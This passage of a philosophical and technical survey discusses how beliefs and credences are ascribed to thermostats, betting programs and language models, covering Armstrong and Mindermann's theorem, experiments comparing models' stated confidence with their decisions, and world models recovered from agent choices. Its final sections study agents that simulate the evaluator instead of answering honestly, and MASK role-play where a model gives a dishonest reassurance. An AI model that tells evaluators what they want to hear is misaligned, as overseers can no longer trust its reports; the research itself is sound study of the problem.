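McCarthy had used the same game to argue that the intentional stance would be necessary even with perfect knowledge of physics. He imagined robots, built from cells in the Game of Life, that know the game's rules and their world's exact initial state. They could simulate their world, but the simulation would always run more slowly than the world, so a robot could never use it to predict what its neighbours were about to do. To compete or cooperate, a robot would need programs that ascribe beliefs and goals to the others. McCarthy said he had no idea how to prove this.

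### Searle's objection

The theory behind McCarthy's thermostat example implies that thermostats have beliefs, and Searle argued in 1980 that this implication refutes it. In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. He therefore took thermostats to be a counterexample to the theory, and thought it a mistake to treat the implication as a surprising discovery about them.

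McCarthy's view commits him to less than this objection suggests. In his 1983 article he pointed out that saying a dog wants to go out doesn't mean claiming that it thinks like a human or knows it is a dog. The statement connects what the dog has done, what it may do next and what a person in a similar state would do. Dennett replied that thermostats differ from people only in degree. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank, so little about it makes its states concern the temperature of a room. If we gave it more senses and more ways to act, its internal workings would suit fewer situations, and we could more naturally say that its states were about its actual surroundings.

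Searle would not have accepted this, because he thought that behaving as if one understands is different from understanding. In his best-known example, someone who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook so good that his written replies pass for those of a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows rules, can't understand anything. McCarthy answered that Searle had confused the person, who corresponds to the hardware, with the process that the rules describe, and that the process understands Chinese.

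But we can leave this dispute open and still ask which ascriptions are better founded. McCarthy quoted the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control in a cold draught will "think" the entire room is cold and overheat the bed. Even if Searle is right that the control literally thinks nothing, ascribing this belief to it explains the hot bed better than ascribing views about Waterloo would.

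### Inferring a credence from two bets

A thermostat has so few states that we can list its beliefs. For most systems, we have to infer beliefs from choices, which we can do in four steps:

1. Assume a goal, and say how much the system values each possible outcome. These values are its *utilities*.
2. Assume that it picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by its credences.
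3. Record what it chooses and what it turns down.
4. Find the credences for which every one of these choices was the best available.

Suppose that a betting program is following a chess game. We offer it a bet that wins 2 if White wins the game and loses 1 otherwise, and it accepts. We then offer it a bet that wins 1 if White wins and loses 1 otherwise, and it refuses. Let p be its credence that White will win, and assume that it values money linearly, so that winning 2 is exactly twice as good as winning 1. Declining a bet is worth 0, so (ignoring ties) the two choices tell us that:

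2p − (1 − p) > 0, and so p > 1/3.

p − (1 − p) < 0, and so p < 1/2.

The program's credence that White will win is therefore between 1/3 and 1/2, and further bets would narrow the range. But this range depends on the utilities we assumed. If each unit lost matters twice as much to the program as each unit won, the conditions become 2p − 2(1 − p) > 0 and p − 2(1 − p) < 0, which put p between 1/2 and 2/3. If instead the program likes betting for its own sake and gets an extra half unit of utility from every bet, p is lower than under either of the other assumptions.

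| Assumed utility | Lowest possible credence | Highest possible credence |
|---|---|---|
| Values money linearly | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Losses count double | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Each bet is worth an extra 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/4 |

The same two choices therefore fit a program that thinks White will probably win or one that thinks White probably won't, depending on the utilities we assume. We could try to find out which assumption is correct by offering the program a bet on a fair coin that wins 1.5 on heads and loses 1 on tails. A program that values money linearly would accept, and one for which losses count double would refuse. But this test works only if the program's credence in heads is 1/2, so we must assume a belief to measure a utility.

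Researchers run into the same dependence when they start from beliefs. Jessica (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, describes a talk whose speaker gave language models medical decisions and inferred their utilities from their choices and reported beliefs. An audience member objected to the word "beliefs". The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. Whatever we call the reported numbers, the inferred utilities will be wrong if the model didn't base its choices on them.

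### When several explanations fit

McCarthy imagined a home climate controller that knows what temperature each member of the family likes. Someone finds the room too hot and thinks of several explanations. Perhaps the controller considers Grandpa more important and is keeping the room warm in case he comes in. Perhaps it has mistaken her for Grandpa, or forgotten what she likes. Or perhaps it is trying to do the right thing but a valve is stuck. The room is equally hot in every case, but the first explanation concerns what the controller values, the next two concern what it believes, and the last concerns neither.

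She can tell some of these apart by saying who she is and seeing whether the room cools. But Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that no amount of behaviour is enough to do this in general. They represented an agent as a reward function, which describes what it wants, combined with a planner, which turns those wants into actions. All of the agent's mistakes and irrational habits are part of the planner. If we can assume any planner, every reward function is compatible with everything the agent does or would do.

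The betting program shows how this happens. Here are three more explanations of its choices:

- It wants nothing except to accept the first bet and refuse the second, and it rationally does both.
- It wants nothing at all, and mechanically accepts the first bet and refuses the second.
- It wants to lose money, but always picks the option that it expects to do worst by its own standard.

The first two explanations fit any credence about White, so if we allow them the bets tell us nothing about what the program believes. The third is stranger but does less harm here, because the two mistakes cancel out and p is again between 1/3 and 1/2. (If the program wanted to lose money and chose rationally, accepting the first bet would require p to be less than 1/3 and refusing the second would require it to be more than 1/2. No credence fits, so the choices do rule out some explanations once we fix how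 the program chooses.)

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't reject such explanations for being more complicated than the sensible one, if we measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that reproduces all of an agent's behaviour has to contain enough information to generate that behaviour. The explanation "it wants to do exactly what it does" contains almost nothing else, so the sensible explanation can be only slightly simpler, and may well be more complicated.

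When Christiano published his proposal, Armstrong commented that inferring beliefs from outputs seems to have the same problem as inferring preferences from them, so an interpreter has to specify the agent's irrationality herself. In his view, this amounts to prescribing the agent's beliefs more than ascribing them.

McCarthy had been more hopeful, expecting that systems of practical interest would not have radically different sets of beliefs that were equally good. Otherwise, he reasoned, we would notice ambiguities about our acquaintances that we could never resolve. He compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, where we guess both the cipher and the message. Nobody proves that the solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the cryptogram is very short.

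The comparison helps explain why the theorem rarely causes trouble in everyday life. A codebreaker insists on a plausible message and a cipher that someone might have used. If she could invent any cipher, she could turn the same letters into any message of the same length. We restrict our explanations of other people in a similar way, by assuming that they want roughly what people want and make the mistakes that people make. McCarthy's acquaintances were all human, so we can learn little from his evidence about systems for which we have no such assumptions.

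Dennett accepted that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there might be no deeper fact about which of them is right. Christiano doesn't need to choose between rival explanations either, but he still has to say which ones are reasonable.

### Do language models have beliefs, on this account?

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. On this view people have beliefs and apples don't, because beliefs help explain the behaviour of people but not of apples. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply the view to cases in which a language model uses a new name to refer to a new thing. They argue that this is easier to explain by ascribing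 beliefs, desires and intentions to the model than by detailing its implementation. For an interpretationist, this is direct evidence that the model has them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) agree that intentions matter here, but they argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, and that it can't plausibly have them. They would therefore deny Lederman and Mahowald's starting point, that the model succeeds in referring to something. An interpretationist who uses this example needs an independent reason to think that the new name refers.

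Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a view they call objective interpretationism. They compare beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of geology. On their view, a system likewise has beliefs and desires if these are part of the best theory of its behaviour, even if it has no structured internal representations that correspond to them. This responds to the worry that beliefs are only in the eye of the beholder, because which theory is best doesn't depend on who is looking. But the comparison is open to question, because geologists infer that plates exist as a cause of earthquakes, whereas an explanation in terms of beliefs may leave open what inside the model causes its answers.

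Goldstein and Lederman also ascribe beliefs to each conversation separately rather than to the whole model. A model that speaks as a cautious doctor in one conversation and a reckless gambler in another need not have inconsistent beliefs, because on this view there are two agents. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, similarly identifies the thing we talk to with a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory, and calls its states quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He defines a quasi-belief exactly as an interpretationist defines a belief, but he is only defining a new term, not claiming that this is what belief really is. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the term useful for saying that the language model Claude seems to quasi-believe that animal welfare is important, without crediting it with human beliefs.

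Murray Shanahan, who studies AI and cognition, is a prominent critic of the literal reading. He accepts that it is convenient to say what a language model "knows" or "thinks", as we might of a simpler device, but he thinks this misleads people about systems that talk so fluently. A bare language model continues text with words that are likely to come next. When someone asks it who first walked on the Moon, its reply is in effect a prediction of which words would probably follow that question in text written by people. People learn to speak in a world they share with other speakers, and Shanahan holds that language makes sense only as part of that shared life.

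His description of the Moon question also suggests a rival explanation that an interpretationist must take seriously. The model's answer shows what it believes about the Moon if its goal is to tell the truth, but only what it believes about texts if its goal is to continue the text in a likely way. Christiano faced the same choice with the chess program that might be trying to win or trying to pass for human. We can try to separate the two goals by asking the question inside a story in which someone else landed first. But a model that then names the fictional astronaut may have understood that the user wants the story continued, so its answer doesn't settle which goal it has.

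People who deny that a model literally has beliefs and desires often make the same inferences as people who think it does. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues write that language models "don't actually want anything", then ask which hidden preferences shape the models' outputs. By preferences they mean preference-like tendencies instilled by training. Inferring these tendencies from a model's choices requires assumptions about its beliefs, just as inferring real preferences would. An interpreter who treats belief as a manner of speaking can therefore still ascribe the wrong beliefs.

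Others doubt that behaviour is the right evidence for belief, or at least that it is enough. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply to the broader trend of studying models' internals, arguing that such methods are too fragile on their own and that interpretations should be grounded in behaviour.

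### Limits on goals and errors

If an interpreter can ascribe any goal she likes, she can use her own knowledge of the answer to pick a goal that makes the program seem to know it too. Suppose a program refuses every bet, and we offer it an even-money bet on White in each of a hundred games. The interpreter waits for each game to end. If White did not win, she says the program wanted to make money and knew the bet would lose. If White won, she says it wanted to lose money and knew the bet would win. She can then credit the program with knowing all hundred results in advance, and every refusal is rational given the goals and beliefs she ascribed.

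To prevent this, she must choose the program's goal without using the answers, and keep the same goal from one game to the next. She may say the goal has changed if she has separate evidence, such as an instruction from the program's owner to start losing money. The goal also can't just be a list of the choices it is supposed to explain, or she will have to extend the list for every new bet and never predict anything.

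She needs similar limits on errors. If she can say that the program made a mistake whenever its choice doesn't fit her account, no choice could ever show that her account is wrong. But she can't rule out errors altogether, since a perfectly rational chess program would never lose a won game. Stephen Stich raised a related objection to Dennett: a perfectly rational agent would also believe everything that follows from its beliefs, which no real system does. She would do better to say in advance what kind of errors she expects. If a chess program searches eight moves ahead, she can say that it overlooks threats beyond its search. This explains why it walks into a trap that takes nine moves to close, but she would need another explanation if it walked into one that takes three.

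Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the interpreter can't get these assumptions from behaviour and simplicity alone. For a thermostat, she can get them from its designer. For some AI systems, the goal is written down. *AI Wellbeing* describes software agents that Park and colleagues built on a language model. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. When such an agent invites others to a party, we have better grounds for saying what it is trying to do than we have for most people. But a written goal is only evidence, because a system may not pursue the goal its designers gave it.

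Where the interpreter can't settle on one goal, she can follow McCarthy and ascribe only what all the reasonable explanations have in common. The three sets of utilities in the table imply different credences for the betting program, but under all of them its credence that White will win is between 1/6 and 2/3. Now suppose White wins a rook, and the program accepts the second bet when we offer it again. Its credence must have risen past 1/2 if it values money linearly, past 2/3 if losses count double, and past 1/4 if it enjoys betting. As long as its utilities haven't changed, we can say it has become more confident in White without knowing which set of utilities is right.

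## Testing belief ascriptions on the behaviour of learned systems

An interpreter who ascribes a credence to explain a few choices has shown only that the credence fits those choices. Predicting choices she has not yet seen is harder. Smolin and Wilder tried to do this with nine language models. They asked each model many different questions about the same uncertain event, inferred a single credence from some of its answers, and checked how well that credence predicted the others.

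### Sixteen questions about one event

They used three kinds of uncertain event, with 500 cases of each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from an American health survey, and the event was that the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the event was that a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social-science experiment comparing two conditions, and the event was that the average result would be higher in the first condition.

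Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. One asked for the probability of the event as a number, and two asked for it on a five-step scale. The other thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. One of these gave no further guidance. The other twelve formed four sets of three, and each set presented the same decision in three ways. For example:

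- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

A system that has credence p in the disease and maximises its expected score should answer yes to all three when 4p − (1 − p) is at least zero, or when p is at least 1/5. The remaining sets replaced the 4 with 2, 9 and 19, giving thresholds of 1/3, 1/10 and 1/20.

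Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret z as the model's credence in the event. If a_j is the answer to prompt j, their equations are:

z ~ P

a_j | z ~ F_j(z), independently for each j

The first equation means that z varies from case to case according to some distribution P, which they estimate. The second means that the answer to prompt j depends on z through a function F_j, with some randomness, and that the answers have nothing else in common. For a yes-or-no decision, with 1 for yes, the function is:

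logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j > 0

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and α_j and β_j are numbers fitted to each prompt. The model's threshold is the value of z at which it is equally likely to say yes or no, which occurs when logit(z) = −α_j/β_j. A larger β_j makes the switch from no to yes sharper. If the threshold is 0.2 and β_j is 2, the model says yes about 16% of the time when z is 0.1, and about 88% of the time when z is 0.4.

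The numerical probability in the model's answer has its own equation, a_j | z ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ). This probability has mean z and varies less when φ is larger.

### Why the functions must be simple

If Smolin and Wilder had allowed any functions at all, a single number could have accounted for any behaviour. We could write a model's thirteen yes-or-no decisions as 0s and 1s after a binary point and call the resulting number z. If F_j returns the j-th digit of z, then z "explains" every decision perfectly, even if the model chose at random. But z only records what the model did, so knowing twelve of its digits would give no basis for predicting the thirteenth.

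Requiring β_j to be positive prevents this, because a higher credence must then make yes more likely in every decision. Suppose a model makes thirteen decisions, each switching sharply from no to yes at a different threshold. As z rises from 0 to 1, each decision changes only once, so only 14 of the 8,192 combinations of answers can occur. If the switches are less sharp, the other combinations are improbable instead of impossible. If a model accepts the bet that wins 2 points but refuses the same bet when it wins 19, no credence makes both choices likely, unless the model's thresholds are very different from the ones the payoffs imply.

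*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind these restrictions, which applies to agents that roughly maximise expected utility. Such an agent may want anything and may choose somewhat at random, but the utility of an action may depend only on the action and the true state of the world. If it could also depend on the evidence, we could again explain any behaviour by saying that the agent wants to do exactly what it does, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

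To test whether the restrictions were too strict, Smolin and Wilder tried two hidden numbers per case instead of one, and also tried more flexible curves that could still only rise. Neither change noticeably improved their predictions.

### How well one credence predicts

They fitted the functions to some of the cases and tested them on a fifth that they had set aside. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. To score the predictions, they took pairs of cases that the model had answered differently and measured how often the predictions ranked the pair correctly. This score, called *concordance*, is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect ranking.

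For the most capable models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variance in the answers. Scores broadly rose with general capability, and less capable models scored much lower.

A statistician could predict a model's decisions without ascribing any beliefs to it, given enough examples of the same kind of decision. So Smolin and Wilder also tried to predict kinds of decision that they had not used in the fitting. They might fit the functions to decisions about bets and costs and then predict decisions with a stated threshold, or fit them to decisions about kidney disease and Werewolf and then predict decisions about experiments. These predictions remained accurate for the most capable models, even when both the format and the subject were new, but were much less accurate for weaker models. Accurate predictions of new kinds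 of decision are better evidence for the ascription, because the predictor can use only the inferred credence and the threshold in the prompt.

In the best models, a single stated probability, without the other fifteen answers, gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the available answers. But a model's stated probabilities could still differ from its real credences. Smolin and Wilder use the stated probabilities to set the scale of z, so if a model always stated half its real credence, the fitted z would also be half as large. We could notice this only because the model would seem to act at half the threshold in its instructions.

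They therefore compared the fitted thresholds with the instructed ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they plotted, came closest to following its instructions. Weaker models often had different thresholds for equivalent decisions, and often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. The effects suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that are not probabilities.

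The thresholds are also evidence against z measuring only something like how alarming a patient's profile looks. Such a measure would also tend to rise and fall with the model's answers, but it alone wouldn't lead the model to switch near 5% when told to use 5% and near 33% when told to use 33%.

Every prompt told the model to write out its reasoning before answering. A capable model could therefore estimate a probability, write it down and compare it with the threshold. It would have a credence by the time it answered, but might not have had one before the prompt. The experiment also covers only one-off decisions about yes-or-no facts. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

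### When models bet against their own forecasts

Other experiments have found much less agreement between models' statements and their behaviour. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to state their confidence in forecasts on questions from the prediction site Metaculus. They then showed the models the market's odds and asked them to place bets, stressing that the bets should follow the models' beliefs.

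They first used a fair coin to check that the models understood the task. If the market price of heads is 0.25, a dollar buys four tickets that each pay a dollar when the coin lands heads. These are worth two dollars on average, so a model maximising its expected money should stake everything on heads. Six of the seven models always chose the right side. But on the real questions, no model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its stated confidence favoured, and the GPT models bet against that side more often than not.

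A market price is evidence, so a model might reasonably revise its estimate after seeing one. Suppose it gives an event a 70% chance and then sees that the market gives it 20%. It might lower its estimate to 30% and make a smaller bet, but it should still bet that the event will happen, because its estimate is above the market's. Betting the other way would be justified only if its estimate fell below 20%. The bets were not random either. When Pal and colleagues ran the experiment with two different utility functions, the sides each model chose under the two had a correlation of about 90%. The bets may therefore reflect a stable credence that differs from the one the model states.

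They found a looser version of the same problem elsewhere. Models that could look up an answer generally did so more often when their confidence was low, but for most models the relationship was moderate at best. When a user said an answer was wrong, models sometimes abandoned answers they had been confident in and defended ones they had little confidence in. Well-calibrated models, whose 70% forecasts come true about 70% of the time, were hardly more consistent than the others. The average correlation between calibration and consistency across the experiments was only 0.17.

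*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar failure to use information that the models seem to have. Their stated confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right, yet they kept answering when a wrong answer carried a heavy penalty and they could have abstained. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered a question, reported their confidence, and then decided whether to give the answer to a user. The reported confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. This suggests that stated confidence is closer to an announcement of what the model will do than to an estimate of its chance of being right.

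Yamin and colleagues devised a test that needs no assumptions about a model's preferences. For example, a model might give each patient in a group a 20% chance of heart disease. If that probability captures all the model's information about the disease, then knowing which of these patients it would diagnose should not help us predict who is ill. If the patients it would diagnose are ill more often than the rest of the group, its decisions contain information missing from its stated probability.

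Yamin and colleagues ran this test on DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5, each with four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations, the model's decisions contained information about who was ill beyond its stated probability. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the prediction error by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5 or 6% for the others. They also checked whether a model moves towards a diagnosis as its stated probability rises. It clearly did in nine combinations and clearly did not in one, while the other six were compatible with a flat stretch somewhere in the range.

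The extra information may come from noise rather than from a model withholding something. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that neither would influence the other. If the model assesses the patient anew each time, its estimates may differ slightly, and two such estimates contain more information than one. Smolin and Wilder's z combines up to 16 answers and should average out much of this variation. In a related test they ran using z, less than 5% extra information remained for capable models on their relative measure. The two measures are not directly comparable, but we would expect this result if much of the mismatch came from noise.

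Passing these tests wouldn't prove that a model holds the belief it states. Yamin and colleagues note that an agent that states random numbers and makes random decisions would pass the test for extra information, because its decisions contain no information about anything. A sophisticated enough liar could pass both tests.

Pal and colleagues disagree with Smolin and Wilder partly over what counts as the belief. Pal and colleagues treat the stated confidence as the belief, and count a contrary bet as a failure to act on it. Smolin and Wilder treat both the statement and the bet as imperfect signs of a hidden credence. The studies also used different models, with those in the earlier study dating from 2024 and 2025. But differences in capability can't fully explain the disagreement, because Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.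 Only their study required models to interpret a market price. It therefore seems reasonable to rely on a strong model's stated probability in simple decisions, but not to assume that it governs the model's behaviour in a new setting.

### Beliefs that change with the conversation

Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini in its prompt that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini then kept saying that it was Qwen, and the researchers found it very hard to make it say otherwise without strong evidence or prompts that resembled attempts to break its safeguards. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They concluded that the original prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself.

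Role-play is different. In one prompt from MASK, a set of tests for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether some documents are safe after an incident. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him they were, and added descriptions of the agent's posture and tone of voice, as a novelist might. With prompts like this one, Gemini almost always went back to calling itself Gemini when told it could stop role-playing. The agent's answer is dishonest by MASK's rules, but the model may not have been trying to make anyone believe it.

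In the Werewolf cases, Smolin and Wilder gave the model a player's role, such as the doctor, but asked it to judge another player, not to deceive one. A credence inferred from their prompts may therefore not be the one that guides the same model when it plays a lying secret agent. Smith and colleagues point out that an animal's beliefs are easier to infer from its behaviour, because we can be fairly sure that it wants to eat and to avoid being eaten. We are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. If the model only talks, we also have no separate actions to compare with its statements. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that write code or use other tools may be easier to interpret, because their actions can contradict their statements.

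Asking a model what it means to assert something is no substitute for such evidence, because a model can have learned the rule that people should believe what they assert without following it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which can be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. The models mostly judged these sentences odd, and accepted them much more often when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. But their written reasoning suggests that they were applying a remembered rule about this philosophical puzzle and not considering what the speaker believes.

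If a prompt can change a belief, we have to ask whether the belief belongs to the model as a whole or to a single conversation. Goldstein and Lederman ascribe beliefs to each conversation, and Smolin and Wilder measured how much the distinction matters. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case without having to settle on a probability. They collected five passages of reasoning for each case and asked for a probability five times after each passage. With 30 cases, this gave 750 answers for each model and each kind of event.

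Roughly half of the variance in answers within a case lay between passages. That share would be about zero if the passages made no difference, and 100% if the passage fully determined the answer, making all five answers after each passage identical. In a second experiment they asked all 16 of their questions after each passage. They could usually predict a model's answers better from other answers that followed the same passage than from answers that followed a different one, but the latter were still useful.

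This supports ascribing some beliefs to a single conversation, but not treating conversations as unrelated to one another. The model's weights give it a tendency towards a particular judgement of each patient, and its reasoning in each conversation shifts that judgement. The figure of one half also concerns only variation within a case. If a model gives one patient a very low probability of illness and another a very high one in every conversation, that difference doesn't count towards the figure.

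### Recovering a world model from choices

The beliefs discussed so far each concern a single event. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that we can recover a description of an entire environment from the choices of any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals. A *world model* is a representation of how the environment behaves that can be used to make predictions. In the theorem, it is a table of approximate probabilities P(s′ | s, a), each the chance that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.

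The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which state it is in.
- The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, and doesn't change over time.
- The agent has at least two possible actions, and can get from any state to any other.
- We can give the agent goals made up of as many as n steps, including goals of the form "achieve this or that".
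- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

They do not assume that the agent is rational or that it has any particular internal design.

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals to see which one it pursues. Suppose that a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door. We tell it either to raise its left arm and then have the door open at most k times in 100 presses, or to raise its right arm and then have the door open more than k times. We can tell from the arm it raises which result it is aiming for. If the door opens on 70% of presses, a perfect agent will raise its right arm when k is 69 or less and its left arm when k is 70 or more. We can therefore find where it switches and infer that the probability is about 0.7, which takes only seven questions if we halve the range of k each time.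 The theorem requires that the agent can get from any state to any other because the robot has to be able to return to the button with the door shut.

For an imperfect agent, the recovered probability P̂ differs from the true probability P by at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.7 and n is 101, the greatest possible error is about 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that does half as well as possible. If the second agent can manage goals of 10,001 steps, the bound falls to 0.0092. So even an agent that often fails must have learned a great deal about its environment if it does this well at very long tasks. But it may know little about rare events. If P is 0.01 and n is 101, the bound is 0.014 even for a perfect agent, which is larger than P itself, so the agent might not know about a fault that occurs once in a hundred presses.

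The result also depends on the agent pursuing goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't recover any useful bounds on the probabilities from an agent that optimises only the immediate result of its next action, even if it does so perfectly. Such an agent has to identify which action is more likely to work, but doesn't have to estimate how likely each one is to work.

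The knowledge of how often the door opens must come from the agent, because the extraction procedure receives only the agent's choices and is the same for every agent and environment that satisfies the assumptions. If we replaced the robot with one that always raised its left arm, the procedure would give the same useless answer for every button. The interpreter only chooses the questions and divides one number by another, so the ascription is a good one by the hard-work test.

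Richens and colleagues show that the robot's choices determine a table of probabilities, but not that the robot stores this table or consults it when it acts. The robot might work out each answer only when we set it the goal, or someone might have worked out all of its choices in advance, as the programmers did for Block's conversation machine.

The theorem also avoids the problem of inferring beliefs and goals together by assuming that the agent pursues the goals we give it. To check that an agent comes close enough to the best possible performance, we would need some idea of what that is, and so would already have to know a good deal about the environment. The extraction doesn't use this knowledge, but without it we may have no good reason to trust the result. Other assumptions may be easier to relax. For example, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and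 Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that can't see everything in their environment.

### Honest agents and agents that please the evaluator

An agent with an accurate world model may still not tell us what is in it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask whether developers can train an agent to do so by rewarding its answers. They describe the environment with a causal model, which specifies what causes what and how probable each outcome is, and the agent's beliefs with a second causal model. They assume that both models contain the same variables, and that the agent is right about which variables it observes and what their values are. The two models may otherwise differ.

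Let Y be the variable that a question is about, and let o be what the agent has observed. The answer y is *truthful* if Y really is y. It is *honest* if, for every other possible answer ŷ,

Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o),

where Pr_A is the probability according to the agent's own model. For example, someone might ask a weather-reporting system whether the sun was shining, when it has seen only the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. If its model makes sunshine more likely than not, "yes" is the honest answer, even if the day was in fact cloudy.

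Developers can't reward honesty directly, because they can't see the agent's model. They might reward true answers instead. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, an agent with enough information and ability is honest exactly when it is truthful. But rewarding true answers requires an evaluator to judge which answers are true, and the evaluator doesn't know everything either.

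Suppose developers train an agent to say whether code is correct, using only code that a human engineer can judge without error. One possible agent reports what it considers most likely. Another predicts what the engineer would say, which Friedl and colleagues call *simulating the evaluator*. Both give the right answer every time during training, so they get the same reward. Their answers differ only when someone later shows them code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the honest agent says is faulty and the other says is fine.

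A training method that is *indifferent* between agents that perform equally well in training does not favour the honest one. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside training, any such method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, even if all the feedback was correct. The evaluator may also make mistakes during training, in a pattern the agent can learn. The honest agent then loses reward whenever it contradicts a mistake, so every agent that performs as well as possible simulates the evaluator.

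The theorem doesn't establish how likely a dishonest agent is when the feedback is correct. It also doesn't apply to methods that favour one agent over another for reasons other than performance. Friedl and colleagues mention using evidence from inside the network to provide feedback, which might distinguish the two agents. Testing whether an agent's answers are consistent probably wouldn't distinguish them. If an agent answered all 16 of Smolin and Wilder's questions by predicting what an evaluator would think, its answers might fit a single credence very well, but that credence would be about the evaluator's verdict.

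The definition of honesty also depends on an assumption, which Friedl and colleagues state in a footnote, that all agents make optimal use of their world models. They recognise that some agents might be better at mathematics or logic than others, but set this aside. The assumption matters in their own example of a bug in code, because whether code has a bug often follows from the code and the rules of the programming language. An agent that knew both and made optimal use of them would never miss such a bug, so the assumption comes close to logical omniscience. If a real agent reads the code carefully, overlooks the bug and says that the code is correct, its answer is not the one that its own model makes most probable, so the definition classes it as dishonest even though it has only made a mistake.

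## Ascribing knowledge from what a state depends on

An interpreter has to assume something about a machine's goals to infer its beliefs from its choices. She can avoid this by asking instead what must be true of the world, given the machine's state. If a doorbell rings only when someone presses the button, she can infer from its ringing that someone has pressed it, without assuming anything about the doorbell's goals.

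In the 1980s, researchers used this idea to define what a machine knows. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) described the usual view in AI at the time, that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or could derive one from others by rules of logic. The paper contrasted this with a *situated-automata* approach, which treats knowledge as a relation between the machine's state and the state of its environment over time.

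### What must be true in each state

In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) define knowledge roughly this way: a machine in state s knows P if P is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in s. A situation includes the environment and the state of every component of the system. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses had used the same notion to analyse distributed systems, such as networks of computers that exchange messages.

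Suppose that a burglar alarm has one sensor on a door and another on a window. Both sensors are perfect, but the alarm stores only the number of things that are open. There are four possible situations:

| Stored number | Possible situations | What the alarm knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both shut | The door is shut and the window is shut |
| 1 | Only the door open, or only the window open | Exactly one of them is open, but not which |
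| 2 | Both open | The door is open and the window is open |

We can count what the alarm knows. Each statement about the door and window is true in some of the four situations and false in the others, so there are 2⁴ = 16 different statements. When the alarm stores 1, it knows the four that are true in both of the remaining situations: that exactly one is open, that at least one is, that at most one is, and the empty truth that each is either open or shut. When it stores 0 or 2, only one situation remains, and it knows eight. (On this definition a machine always knows everything that follows from what it knows.)

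The alarm's parts can know more together than separately. If the stored number is 1 and the door sensor's signal is "open", together they imply that the window is shut, though neither does alone.

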